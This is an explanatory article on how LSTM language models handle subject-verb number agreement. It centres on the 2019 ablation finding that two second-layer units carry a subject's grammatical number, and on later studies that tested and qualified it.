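# Long-range number units in LSTM language models

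## Subject-verb agreement as a test, and how an LSTM remembers

In English, a present-tense verb with a third-person subject has to match that subject in number, as in "the boy near the car greets" and "the boys near the car greet". Since 2016, researchers have used this subject-verb number agreement to test whether neural networks learn grammar from plain text without being taught it. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) analyzed one network that did well on the test. They found that it depends on just two of its 1,300 memory cells, or units, to carry the subject's number past other nouns to the verb. They called these two cells "long-range number units".

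Subject-verb agreement makes a good test because the verb's form depends on how the sentence is built. In "the boys near the car greet", the verb agrees with "boys", the head of the subject, because "near the car" only describes the boys. Agreeing with the closest noun, "car", would wrongly give "greets". Counting back a fixed number of words does not work either, since a phrase of any length can come between the head and the verb. *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016), which started this line of testing, uses the sentence openings "the toys of the boy" and "the toys that the boy" as an example. They have the same nouns in the same order and differ by only one word. The next verb agrees with "toys" after the first opening ("the toys of the boy are") and with "boy" after the second ("the toys that the boy likes").

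An attractor is a noun between the subject and the verb that can lead to the wrong verb form. The effect is strongest when the noun differs in number from the subject, as "car" does from "boys". Linzen and colleagues use the word only for nouns that differ in this way, and all the attractor counts below include only those nouns.

### How to score a language model

A language model is a network with one job: given the words so far, it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary as the next one. Nobody marks subjects or verbs for it. To score agreement, a researcher feeds in the sentence up to the verb and compares two of those probabilities. The model passes if

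$$P(\text{greet} \mid \text{the boys near the car}) > P(\text{greets} \mid \text{the boys near the car})$$

Accuracy is the share of sentences in which the model assigns the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, even if neither is the most probable next word. Random guessing would score 50%.

In the Wikipedia sentences that Linzen and colleagues collected, 68% of subjects are singular, so a model that always preferred the singular form would score 68%, not 50%, without using the subject. Scores can also fall well below 50%, which means that something in the sentence is leading the model to prefer the wrong verb form.

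Sentences built from a fixed template make this easier to read. A short code gives the number of each noun in order of appearance, S for singular and P for plural, so "the boys near the car" is a PS sentence. SS and PP are congruent conditions, SP and PS incongruent ones. Three crude rules would score as follows:

| Condition | Opening | Correct verb | Agree with last noun | Always plural | Agree with first noun |
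|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS | the boy near the car | greets | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| SP | the boy near the cars | greets | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| PS | the boys near the car | greet | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| PP | the boys near the cars | greet | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The incongruent rows reveal whether a network matches the verb to the last noun, and comparing singular with plural subjects reveals a fixed preference for one verb form. This template cannot detect a network that matches the verb to the first noun.

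### What a unit keeps from word to word

A next-word predictor that reads "the boys near the car" has to hold on to "plural" while it reads three more words, one of which is a singular noun. The LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a recurrent network, meaning that it reads one word at a time and passes its own activity forward to the next step. Each of its units has a cell state, written $C$, which is the value it keeps in memory. At word number $t$ the unit updates that value and then produces an output $h$:

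$$C_t = f_t\,C_{t-1} + i_t\,\tilde{C}_t$$

$$h_t = o_t \tanh(C_t)$$

Three of these symbols are gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at every word:

- The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old value survives. The name is unhelpful, because $f_t = 1$ means perfect memory and $f_t = 0$ means complete forgetting.
- The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new candidate value $\tilde{C}_t$, which lies between −1 and 1, gets written into memory.
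- The output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the stored value the rest of the network can see at this word. The function tanh squeezes the value into the range from −1 to 1 first.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could carry a plural. Suppose a unit uses a positive value for plural and a negative one for singular. At "boys" the forget gate is 0, the input gate is 1 and the candidate value is 0.9, so the cell state becomes 0.9. At "near", "the" and "car" the forget gate is 1 and the input gate is 0, so the update keeps the old value and adds nothing to it. The state is therefore still 0.9 after "car". If the output gate then opens, the unit outputs tanh(0.9), about 0.72, and its connections to the plural verb forms can raise the probability of "greet".

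This storage can fail in two ways. If the forget gate sits at 0.8 over those three words, the state fades to 0.9 × 0.8³, or about 0.46. If the forget gate drops to 0 at "car" while the input gate opens, the unit replaces "plural" with "singular", the number of the attractor. The equations therefore allow a unit to store number across any distance, provided its gates open and close at the right words. The unit computes its gates from the current input and from the outputs of the units in its layer at the previous word, so one unit can help to open or close the gates of another. Experiments are needed to find out whether training on ordinary text ever produces such an arrangement.

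### What researchers knew by 2018

Linzen and colleagues started with an easy version of the task. They took about 1.35 million Wikipedia sentences with a present-tense verb, cut each one off before the verb, and trained an LSTM with 50 units to predict whether the verb was singular or plural. They used 9% of these problems for training and kept 90% for testing, so that the test set would have enough of the rarer constructions. The network got 0.83% of the test problems wrong.

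That figure makes the network look somewhat better than it is. Even a network that saw only the common nouns of each sentence, in order, got just 4.2% wrong, because most verbs are close to their subjects. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the full network had an error rate of 6.5% with singular subjects and 5.4% with plural ones, compared with 46.4% overall for the nouns-only network. With four attractors, the full network's error rate was 17.6%. It was evidently using the small words between the nouns, such as "of" and "that". It did much worse when such a word was optional and the writer left it out. With one attractor inside a relative clause, its error rate was 9.9% when a word like "that" introduced the clause and 25% when nothing did.

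Linzen and colleagues then trained a network of the same size on next-word prediction, without explicitly training it to predict the verb's number. The error rate rose to 6.78% overall, and the model did worse than chance on sentences with several attractors. A much larger language model from Google, with two layers of 8,192 units and a billion words of training text, made errors on 28.5% of sentences with a single attractor. They concluded that next-word prediction was not enough to teach a network this kind of dependency.

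The conclusion lasted about two years, until Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues (2018) trained new language models on the same corpus with the same split in *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better*. The table gives error rates in percent by number of attractors; the approximate values were read from a chart.

| Language model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
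| 50 units, 2016 | 6.8 | 32.6 | ≈50 | ≈65 | ≈70 |
| 50 units, 2018 | 2.4 | 8.0 | 15.7 | 26.1 | 34.65 |
| 350 units, 2018 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 5.7 | 9.7 | 13.8 |

Kuncoro and colleagues emphasize capacity, and the change from the second row to the third supports them. But the first two rows have the same number of units, so much of the 2016 failure must have come from the training settings. They also re-ran Google's model and got an error rate of 8.0% with one attractor, compared with 28.5% two years earlier. Both teams used the same pretrained network, so the difference must come from how they prepared and ran the test.

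In the same paper's test set, 94.7% of the 1.21 million sentences have no attractor, and only 561 have four. A network can therefore have high average accuracy without the ability the test is meant to measure.

Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, addressed a different weakness, which is that a model could get the verb right from meaning instead of grammar. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", for example, it could rely on the fact that dogs bark and neighbourhoods do not. So they took sentences from treebanks, which are collections of text with grammatical annotation, and replaced every content word with a random word of the same part of speech and inflection. This kept the grammar but removed the meaning, turning "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" into "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance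 and finds". They did this in four languages, for several kinds of number agreement besides subject and verb, always with at least three words between the agreeing words.

| Language | Original sentences | LSTM, original | LSTM, nonsense | LSTM with five-word window, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 119 | 92.1% | 85.5% | 78.0% |
| English | 41 | 81.0% | 74.1% | 58.2% |
| Hebrew | 373 | 94.7% | 80.8% | 77.5% |
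| Russian | 442 | 96.1% | 88.8% | 85.7% |

The network's accuracy dropped only slightly on nonsense sentences, while a conventional model that counts five-word sequences did about as badly on them as simply picking the more frequent verb form. Word associations therefore cannot explain most of the network's success. In Italian, the team also tested native speakers on the same sentences, and they got 94.5% of the originals and 88.4% of the nonsense right. The network scored two to three points lower.

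The results vary more than the averages suggest. The English results rest on 41 sentences and two constructions, and some of those sentences are ambiguous. For example, the last word of "if you have any questions or need" could also be a noun. The last column of the table shows that a long memory adds little in some languages. On nonsense sentences in Hebrew and Russian, an LSTM limited to five words at a time scores within about three points of the full one. The longer memory helps much more in English, where the gap is sixteen points. Gulordava and colleagues also ran their English model on the attractor sentences from 2016, where it far outperformed the older language models and came close to the network that Linzen's team had trained on number directly.

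Their English model is the network that Lakretz and colleagues later analyzed. It turns each word into a list of 650 numbers, passes that list through two layers of 650 LSTM units each, and ends in an output layer that assigns probabilities to a vocabulary of 50,000 words. It was trained on text from a 90-million-word sample of the English Wikipedia and was not adjusted for agreement afterwards. Units are usually numbered 1 to 650 in the first layer and 651 to 1300 in the second, which feeds the output layer directly.

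### Structure or shortcut

By mid-2018, it was fairly clear that an ordinary LSTM language model could pass the agreement test, but people disagreed about what passing it meant.

Kuncoro and colleagues, who had helped to establish the success, also gave one of the main reasons to doubt it. In their conference talk on the paper, they said that the subject is the first noun in around 80% of the test sentences with several attractors. A network could therefore do very well by storing only the number of the first noun. They built a control condition that breaks the link between first noun and subject, and concluded that first nouns had confounded the LSTM's results.

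The nonsense experiment rules out shortcuts based on meaning, but not ones based on position, such as the first-noun rule. Swapping content words doesn't change where the nouns are, so the rule works as well on nonsense as on the original sentences. Sentences like "the boys near the car greet" don't rule it out either, because the rule is right in all four conditions.

Kuncoro and colleagues had a second reason to think that the LSTM was missing some structure. They compared it with a recurrent neural network grammar, a model that builds a phrase-structure tree as it reads and compresses each finished phrase into one element, so that "the flowers in the vase" can be represented much like "flowers". This model made around 30% fewer errors on sentences with four or five attractors. A plain LSTM that received the same trees as extra input symbols did not improve. If the plain LSTM had already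 been representing phrases properly, building them into the model should not have reduced errors that much.

Linzen and Leonard (2018), in *Distinct patterns of syntactic agreement errors in recurrent networks and humans*, looked at which mistakes a network makes, and whether people make the same ones. People do make them. Psychologists have known since at least 1991 that speakers who hear "the key to the cabinets" and have to finish the sentence will sometimes continue with "are". Linzen and Leonard recruited 384 participants, showed them openings of two kinds, and asked them to choose between "is" and "are":

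- "The demo tape from the popular rock singers", where the attractor is in a prepositional phrase.
- "The demo tape that promoted the rock singers", where it is in a relative clause.

People and networks both made more errors when the nouns differed in number, and both made more with a singular subject and a plural attractor than the other way round. People had slightly more trouble with the prepositional phrase than with the relative clause, though the difference was statistically significant in only one of the three versions of the task taken alone. The networks had much more trouble with the relative clause. In their worst condition, the error rate was 30% for networks with 50 units and 24% for networks with 1,000.

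A follow-up by Linzen and Leonard suggested why. They gave the large networks "the lion that the tigers", "the lion that the hungry tigers" and "the lion that the extremely hungry tigers", and tested which verb form the networks predicted next, both before and after the verb "ate". The next verb should be plural before "ate", to agree with "tigers", and singular after it, to agree with "lion". As the clause got longer, the networks did better after "ate" but worse before it, where they increasingly predicted a singular verb even though "tigers" was the last word they had read. This is what we would expect if they used a rule of thumb that relative clauses are short, so that after enough words the clause is probably over. A network that represented the clause properly would keep predicting a plural verb until the clause's verb appeared.

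This is good evidence of a shortcut, but not of the first-noun shortcut, and the two are hard to reconcile. A network that always agreed with the first noun would make no errors on "the bird that ate the worms", but Linzen and Leonard's networks did, and they made more when a second plural noun followed ("near the trees"). Their networks were also trained explicitly to choose between singular and plural, as in 2016, rather than as language models. One kind of training may produce a habit that the other doesn't, so the result bears only indirectly on Gulordava's network.

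The rest of the evidence from that year did not settle the question. In *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2018), an LSTM language model did poorly on many of the constructed sentence pairs in a large test set, which fits the idea that corpus sentences had been too easy a test. Gulordava and colleagues could reply that the constructions they tested are rare and vary in what separates the two agreeing words, so their network was at least not just reproducing frequent patterns. They drew their own conclusion in favour of abstract grammar only tentatively.

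Researchers continued to raise this worry in later papers. Mitchell and Bowers (2020), in *Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously*, showed that recurrent networks also learn number agreement in sentence structures that no natural language has and that people struggle to process. Li, Wisniewski and Crabbé (2021), in *Are Transformers a Modern Version of ELIZA?*, studied a related French rule, in which a past participle agrees with an object that comes before it. They sorted about 68,000 sentences by how many of four surface rules, including the first-noun rule, gave the right answer. Their LSTMs scored 96.4% where all four rules worked and 34.9% where none did. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) points out that agreeing with the leftmost noun would give a perfect score on the subject-verb sentences of BLiMP, a widely used grammar test for language models. It adds,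 fairly, that the existence of a shortcut does not prove that a model uses it.

In all of these tests, a researcher feeds in words, reads off two probabilities, and infers from the pattern of errors what happened inside the network. A structural mechanism and a good enough shortcut can produce the same pattern over most sentences, and each new control set rules out only the shortcuts that somebody has thought of. Other groups had trained classifiers to detect grammatical properties from a network's activity, but Lakretz and colleagues note that this shows what information is present and gives only indirect evidence of how the network uses it.

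In 2016 Linzen and colleagues took a first look inside their supervised network by plotting the activity of all 50 units while it read short constructed sentences. One unit held the number of the main subject throughout. Another followed the most recent noun. A third tracked the main subject through a prepositional phrase, reset at the word "that", and switched to the subject of the relative clause, though its record of the number gradually faded in longer clauses. A fourth tracked whether the sentence was currently inside an embedded clause. The plots suggested what these units did, but Linzen and colleagues said their analysis was only a beginning, and they did not switch any of the units off to see whether the network needed it. They had also trained the network only on number, whereas Gulordava's language model had learnt agreement as a by-product of predicting Wikipedia text. Nobody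 yet knew where among that model's 1,300 units it stored the plural of "boys" while reading "near the car".

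## The 2019 discovery: two units that carry the subject's number

Lakretz and colleagues searched for that storage place with ablation, a method they took from neuroscience. They fixed one unit's activation at zero, ran the test sentences again, and compared the accuracy with that of the intact network. If a single unit stores the plural of "boys" while the network processes "near the car", ablating it should cause errors, but if hundreds of units store the number jointly, ablating any one of them should hardly affect accuracy.

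### The test sentences

Wikipedia sentences differ from each other in many ways at once, which makes it hard to say why a damaged network fails on some of them. Lakretz and colleagues kept the corpus sentences that Linzen's team had collected, but added sentences of their own from seven templates:

| Template | Example with singular nouns | Words between subject and verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | the boy greets the guy | 0 |
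| Adv | the boy probably greets the guy | 1 |
| 2Adv | the boy most probably greets the guy | 2 |
| CoAdv | the boy openly and deliberately greets the guy | 3 |
| NamePP | the boy near Pat greets the guy | 2 |
| NounPP | the boy near the car greets the guy | 3 |
| NounPPAdv | the boy near the car kindly greets the guy | 4 |

In the template names, "PP" is short for prepositional phrase. As a condition code it still means two plural nouns.

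A program filled the templates at random from small pools of words: 20 nouns for subjects and objects, 15 verbs, 10 adverbs, 5 prepositions, 10 names and 10 nouns for places. The team chose the words so that no combination would be absurd. The four templates without a second noun before the verb each have two conditions, singular and plural. NounPP and NounPPAdv each have all four combinations of singular and plural, and NamePP has only SS and PS, since a name such as "Pat" is always singular. That makes 18 conditions of 600 sentences each, or 10,800 sentences in total. The team left out relative clauses, as in "the boy that the girls like greets the guy", because the verb inside the clause must agree with its own subject.

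The intact network scored at least 98.7% whenever nothing between subject and verb had a different number from the subject. On the incongruent NounPP conditions it scored 87.2% (SP) and 92.0% (PS). Adding an adverb after the second noun raised those scores to 91.2% and 99.2%, even though it put the verb further from the subject, so distance is not the main difficulty here. The network also did better with plural subjects than with singular ones in these two templates. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that it may default to the plural verb form, which is more frequent in English because it is also the infinitive. In NamePP, however, the network got only 68.9% right with a plural subject and a singular name ("the boys near Pat").

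### Switching off 1,300 units, one at a time

Two of the 1,300 ablations stood out. In the table below, a dash means that accuracy fell by less than 10 percentage points, the cut-off Lakretz and colleagues used in reporting their results.

| Test | Condition | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Adv, 2Adv | S and P | 99.3–100% | – | – |
| CoAdv | S | 98.7% | – | 82% |
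| CoAdv | P | 99.3% | 79.2% | – |
| NamePP | PS | 68.9% | 39.9% | – |
| NounPP | SS | 99.2% | – | – |
| NounPP | SP | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
| NounPP | PS | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
| NounPP | PP | 99.0% | 78.3% | – |
| NounPPAdv | SP | 91.2% | – | 54.0% |
| NounPPAdv | PS | 99.2% | 63.7% | – |
| NamePP, NounPPAdv | other congruent conditions | 99.3–99.8% | – | – |
| Linzen's corpus sentences | mixed | 93.9% | 75.3% | – |

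Without unit 776, the network has trouble with plural subjects but little trouble with singular ones. Removing unit 988 has the opposite effect. Lakretz and colleagues therefore call 776 the plural unit and 988 the singular unit. Both are in the second layer. None of the other 1,298 units has a comparable effect when removed.

Accuracy hardly drops on the easy templates, because many other units also carry number over short distances. CoAdv shows an intermediate drop of about 17 to 20 points when three words separate the subject from the verb, although it has no second noun to mislead the network. The two units therefore help carry number over a distance even without an attractor.

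Lakretz and colleagues describe the scores in the incongruent conditions as around chance level, which is fair for 48.0%, 54.2% and 54.0% but loose for 63.7% and 39.9%. The damaged network computes the same probabilities every time it reads the same sentence, so a score near 50% does not mean that it guesses. A score of 48.0% means that the correct verb form gets the higher probability in 288 sentences and the lower in 312. The pool has only 15 verbs, so part of this split may come from verbs for which the network gives one form the higher probability whatever the subject is. A damaged network that always agreed with the last noun would have scored 0% in this condition.

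Removing unit 776 lowers accuracy from 99.0% to 78.3% in the PP condition of NounPP ("the boys near the cars"). This is surprising because both nouns are plural, and defaulting to the plural verb would also give the right answer. Removing unit 988 barely changes accuracy in the matching SS condition. The PP drop mostly disappears when an adverb comes before the verb. The paper does not discuss this pattern, and neither the last noun nor the frequency of the plural form explains it.

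The table does not settle the old worry about the first noun either, since every template begins with the subject.

### Why the corpus sentences hid the singular unit

On Linzen's corpus sentences, ablating unit 776 lowered accuracy by 18.6 points, while ablating unit 988 had no comparable effect. That test alone would have revealed only one of the two number units. Lakretz and colleagues take this as a reason to use carefully constructed sentences, since the corpus test averages over many kinds of sentence. But averaging should dilute the effects of both units, so it does not by itself explain why only the singular unit, 988, went undetected.

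The likely reason is how Gulordava and colleagues built this version of the test. They sampled 2,000 sentences each with zero, one and two attractors, and kept all 1,329 with three and all 347 with four. Nearly three quarters of the set therefore has an attractor, a far larger share than in the original corpus. A singular subject with four attractors needs four plural nouns in a row, and plural nouns are rarer than singular ones.

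A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose every noun has a 68% chance of being singular, the share of singular subjects in the data of Linzen and colleagues, regardless of the nouns around it. Sentences with one attractor would then have singular and plural subjects equally often, but about 90% of those with four attractors would have plural subjects. Over the whole set, around 49% of sentences would have a plural subject with singular attractors, and 25% a singular subject with plural ones. On the NounPP template, the loss is 44 points for the plural combination and 33 for the singular one. Multiplying the shares by these losses predicts a drop of about 22 points without unit 776 and about 8 without unit 988.

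The actual drops were 18.6 points and less than 10. The close match may be partly luck, because nouns in real sentences are not independent and a sentence with three attractors may not behave like a NounPP sentence. Still, the calculation shows that a singular unit nearly as important as the plural one could stay below the 10-point cut-off in this set.

### How the gates store a number

To find out what the two units do, Lakretz and colleagues first worked out how an LSTM unit could ideally carry a number across an attractor, then compared this with the real units. As in the earlier example of a unit that stores the plural of "boys", the ideal unit clears its cell and writes the number at the subject, then holds it and keeps out new input until the verb. In their scheme, a plural unit also opens its input gate only for a plural subject, and a singular unit only for a singular one. The output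 gate has to open at "car", one word before the verb, because the network predicts each word right after reading the one before it.

The team then plotted the gates and cell states of units 776 and 988, averaged over all the sentences in each NounPP condition. Both units follow the scheme closely. The input gate and cell state of unit 776 react to plural subjects in the same way that those of unit 988 react to singular ones. The plots provide a second line of evidence for the labels "plural" and "singular" that does not depend on ablation.

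The real units differ from the ideal at one point, the word right after the subject, where the input gate is lower than at the subject but not zero. Lakretz and colleagues offer an explanation, which they call speculative, based on compound nouns. In "the school buses", the verb agrees with "buses", so a unit that shut its input gate right after "school" would keep the wrong number. Leaving the gate partly open for one more word would allow a correction. The delay does no harm in "the boys near the car", because the word after the subject is "near" and the misleading noun comes later.

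The half-open gate also explains why, in the plots, the singular unit's cell state is below −1 just before the verb when the subject is singular. A candidate value is always between −1 and 1, so a unit that starts from an empty cell and writes only once can't fall below −1. It has to write at least twice, and the gate lets it write again at the word after the subject.

The table below follows a plural unit through the sentence. The gate and candidate values are invented for illustration. The minus sign is there because each of the two real units uses negative values for the grammatical number it tracks.

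| Word read | Forget gate $f$ | Input gate $i$ | Candidate $\tilde{C}$ | Cell state $C$ | Cell state if $f$ = 0.9 after "boys" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| boys | 0 | 1 | −0.9 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| near | 1 | 0.4 | −0.9 | −1.26 | −1.17 |
| the | 1 | 0 | any | −1.26 | −1.05 |
| car | 1 | 0 | any | −1.26 | −0.95 |

At "near", the unit keeps its old value and adds 40% of the new candidate:

$$C = 1 \times (-0.9) + 0.4 \times (-0.9) = -1.26$$

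That value stays the same through "the" and "car". If the output gate then opens fully, the unit outputs tanh(−1.26), or about −0.85. Without the extra write at "near", it would output tanh(−0.9), or about −0.72. The half-open gate therefore makes the signal somewhat stronger in this example, though this may not be why it developed.

The last column shows the effect of a slightly leaky forget gate. With $f$ = 0.9 at each of the three words after the subject, the cell state before the verb is −0.95 instead of −1.26, a loss of 25%. The output shrinks less, from −0.85 to −0.74, because tanh flattens out far from zero. Over this distance the model would probably still choose the correct verb form. But the loss compounds with each word, and if the phrase went on for ten more, the cell state would shrink to −0.33 and the output to about −0.32. A unit that has to work over long and unpredictable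 distances needs a forget gate very close to 1.

The timing of the input gate is just as important. If the gate were at 0.4 instead of 0 at the attractor "car", and the candidate value for a singular noun were +0.9, the cell state would move back from −1.26 to −0.90. The gates therefore have to respond differently to "boys" and "car", even though both are nouns. They do this using signals from other units, especially one that tracks the sentence's structure.

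### From the stored value to the verb

A number in memory only helps if it changes the prediction. The output layer gives every word in the vocabulary a score, which is a weighted sum of the outputs of the 650 second-layer units, and then turns the scores into probabilities. For the choice between two verb forms, only the difference between their scores counts:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{greet})}{P(\text{greets})} = \sum_j \left(w_{\text{greet},j} - w_{\text{greets},j}\right) h_j + \text{constant}$$

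Here $h_j$ is the output of unit $j$, $w_{\text{greet},j}$ is the weight from that unit to the word "greet", and the constant covers any fixed preference for one word over the other. A unit can influence agreement directly only if its weights to singular and plural verb forms differ.

Lakretz and colleagues looked at the weights from units 776 and 988 to all the verbs in their test sentences. For both units, the weights to singular forms and those to plural forms fall into separate groups. Units 651 and 1300, which they picked arbitrarily for comparison, show no such separation.

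The signs of the weights explain why a negative value can stand for "plural" and still favour a plural verb. Take the output of −0.85 from the example, and suppose that the unit has a weight of −1 to "greet" and +1 to "greets" (again invented numbers). Its contribution to the difference is

$$(-1 - 1) \times (-0.85) = 1.7$$

The product of the two negatives is positive, so the unit multiplies the odds of "greet" against "greets" by $e^{1.7}$, or about 5.5. A unit with +0.85 instead of −0.85 and weights of the opposite sign would have the same effect. The LSTM equations don't favour either sign, so the negative code is probably an accident of how training started.

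Weights alone can mislead, since a strong connection from a unit that is inactive before the verb adds nothing. In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), a follow-up study on an Italian network, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues therefore multiplied each weight by the unit's average activity one word before the verb. For the English units, the plots already show that the cell states are far from zero at that point.

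### What zeroing a unit can and cannot show

The ablations show that the intact network uses unit 776 to make verbs agree with plural subjects across an attractor. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between the unit's activity and the subject's number. But a drop in accuracy when a unit is removed does not by itself show that the unit stores the plural, and a unit may still play a part even if removing it does not lower accuracy.

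Accuracy measures only whether the correct verb form scores higher than the incorrect one, not by how much. Suppose that unit 776 always adds 1.7 to the difference between the two scores after a plural subject. In "the boys greet", the other units might add 2.0. The total is 3.7 with the unit and 2.0 without it, so the network gets the sentence right both times. In "the boys near the car greet", the attractor "car" might change the other units' contribution to −1.0. The total is then +0.7 with the unit and −1.0 without it, so the network chooses the wrong form when the unit is ablated. Ablation therefore lowers accuracy only on the harder sentence, even though the unit contributes the same amount in both.

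The Italian study also reports a more sensitive measure than accuracy, the probability of the correct form divided by the sum of both forms' probabilities. In the invented example, removing the unit would lower this measure from 0.98 to 0.88 in the easy sentence, while accuracy would stay at 100%.

Evidence suggests that something like this happens in the English network. Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020) studied the same network and sentences in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, but did not switch off single units. They started with a stand-in for a noun without grammatical number, a list of numbers halfway between those representing the subject's singular and plural forms. They moved step by step from this neutral point to the real noun and calculated how much each route through the network contributed to the correct verb's lead.

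The most influential route ran from the subject into the second layer's cell state and stayed there until the verb. Of the 650 units in that layer, units 776 and 988 stood out. (Lu and colleagues number them 125 and 337 because they count from zero within the second layer.) This is good confirmation because the method has little in common with ablation.

It differs from the ablations on two points, though. Lu and colleagues found that the two units also matter in Simple sentences, where each had at least a 97% chance of having more influence than a randomly chosen unit in the layer. They conclude that "long-range" is the wrong name. As the invented example shows, both results can be true because the units can contribute in easy sentences without being necessary there. Lu and colleagues also call them the only units that are important over short distances, but a ranking cannot support that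 claim because the other 648 units, though individually weaker, may have a large combined influence.

They also found that both units are influential whether the subject is singular or plural, whereas the ablations tie each unit to only one of the two. They attribute this difference to the fact that setting a unit to zero does not make it neutral. In the ideal scheme, the plural unit clears its cell at a singular subject and writes nothing, so its output is already zero. Zeroing it therefore changes nothing in sentences with singular subjects, but in sentences with plural subjects it replaces the signal for "plural" with the value the unit would have after a singular subject. On this view, part of the division between 776 and 988 comes from the choice of zero. The labels still reasonably describe what the units store, because the gate plots show the same division in the intact network.

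For this reason, later studies often replace a unit's activity with its average over many sentences. This keeps the unit at a typical level of activity while removing its information about the particular sentence. In the invented example, a plural unit that outputs −0.85 after plural subjects and 0 after singular ones has an average of about −0.43 over a balanced set. Fixing the unit at that value would weaken the plural signal in plural sentences and create a false one in singular sentences, so the model might do worse on both. The choice of replacement value can therefore change which sentences appear to depend on the unit. The drawbacks of using the average are that it depends on the mix of sentences included and that the unit may never take that value by itself.

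The problem with setting values to zero is even clearer for gates. A forget gate at 0 wipes the memory and an output gate at 0 silences the unit, so zeroing them removes far more than information about number. To test the routes they had found, Lu and colleagues used averages instead. In NounPP sentences, they let only the candidate values at the subject vary normally and fixed the candidate values and gates everywhere else at their averages. Accuracy was 70%, compared with 87% for the full network in their evaluation. Fixing only the candidate values at the subject lowered accuracy to 51%, while fixing only those at the second noun raised it to 93%. The increase suggests that much of the full network's error comes from writing the second noun's number into memory. These experiments show that the network depends on what it writes at the subject, but because they treat each layer as a whole,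 they don't show that two units are enough to store it.

### What a one-at-a-time search misses

If two units carry the same information, a search that removes one unit at a time will find neither, because the other is still in place. Testing every combination is not practical, as 1,300 units form 844,350 pairs and about 365 million triples. The Italian study ranks the units by their individual effects and then removes the top ones together. This takes far fewer tests, but units that duplicate each other will rank low and may never be included in the group that is removed.

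De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, replaced the search with an optimization. Their procedure learns which units to overwrite and what values to write into them, with the aim of making the English network prefer the other verb form. It pays a penalty for every unit it uses, and another for changing the network's other predictions. When it overwrote the chosen units at every word before the verb, it reversed the network's preference in 99.3% of cases with 3.3 units on average. Over 25 runs, it chose these units:

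| Unit | Layer | Share of runs | Learned value, "singular" | Learned value, "plural" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79 | first | 100% | −0.05 | 0.53 |
| 498 | first | 100% | 0.53 | −0.32 |
| 776 | second | 100% | −1.00 | 0.52 |
| 630 | first | 56% | 0.43 | −0.36 |
| 988 | second | 44% | 0.19 | −1.00 |
| 224 | first | 32% | −0.67 | 0.48 |

Units 776 and 988 turn up again, making this the third method to identify them. Unit 988 appears in fewer than half of the runs, but this is not strong evidence against it, because the penalty makes the procedure less likely to add a unit once the others can reverse the verb.

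The learned values support the doubts about zero. To reverse the verb's number, the procedure pushed unit 776 to −1.00 in one direction and past zero to 0.52 in the other. If the label "singular" for the −1.00 value means that the intervention makes the verb singular, the value contradicts the 2019 finding that negative values of this unit signal a plural. If it means that the original sentence was singular, the values agree with the 2019 findings, and the procedure adds a strong plural signal to singular sentences through unit 776 and a strong singular signal to plural sentences through unit 988. The second reading seems more likely, but De Cao and colleagues do not comment on it.

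They also conclude that these units have no other discernible role, because the procedure could reverse the verb's number with little change to the network's other predictions. Ablation scores on agreement tests could not have shown this, because they measure only a unit's effect on agreement. But the new evidence comes from the same kind of template sentences, which offer few opportunities to detect another function.

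The main new finding is units 79 and 498, which the procedure chose in every run although the single-unit ablations had not singled them out. Both are in the first layer, which cannot affect the verb directly. In another version of the experiment, De Cao and colleagues overwrote units only at the subject. Overwriting five units this way reversed the verb's number in 88.8% of cases, and every unit the procedure chose was in the first layer. They suggest that these units start the memory for number and that other units or cell states then hold it. Units 776 and 988 fit the second role because they are in the layer above and keep their values until the verb.

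## Short-range number units in the rest of the network

Without unit 988, the network still gets "the boy probably greets" right, so other units must also carry the singular from "boy" to the verb. A year before the ablations, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, had looked for number information throughout the same English network.

### Reading number from the network's activity

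They used diagnostic classifiers, which are small separate models that predict from the network's activity at one word whether the main verb will be singular or plural. If a classifier beats chance on new sentences, the activity must contain information about number. They trained ten classifiers on 1,000 Wikipedia sentences with five words between subject and verb. Each layer had one classifier for its outputs, one for its cell states and one for each of its three kinds of gate.

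They then compared sentences in which the language model chose the right verb form with sentences in which it chose the wrong one. Averaged over all words, the classifier for the second layer's cell states was 91% accurate on sentences the model got right and 65% accurate on those it got wrong. For the first layer's cell states, the figures were 76% and 58%. Number is easier to read from the second layer, where ablation experiments later located both long-range units.

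To find out whether the network stores number in the same form throughout a sentence, Giulianelli and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each word position and tested it at all the other positions. In these sentences, the attractor came three words after the subject, and the verb came six words after the subject. Classifiers trained on any of the five words between subject and verb worked about equally well across positions, but those trained at the subject or at the verb did poorly elsewhere. The researchers conclude that the network uses at least two codes, a brief "surface" code around the subject and a more stable "deep" code after it. Their classifiers could use every unit in the layer, including units 776 and 988, so part of the stable code may come from those two.

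When the language model chose the wrong verb form, the classifiers were already less accurate at the subject and at the next word, before any attractor had appeared. After the attractor, their accuracy fell below 50%, probably because they were detecting the attractor's number, which is the opposite of the subject's. Giulianelli and colleagues conclude instead that the information is gone, but accuracy would then be about 50%.

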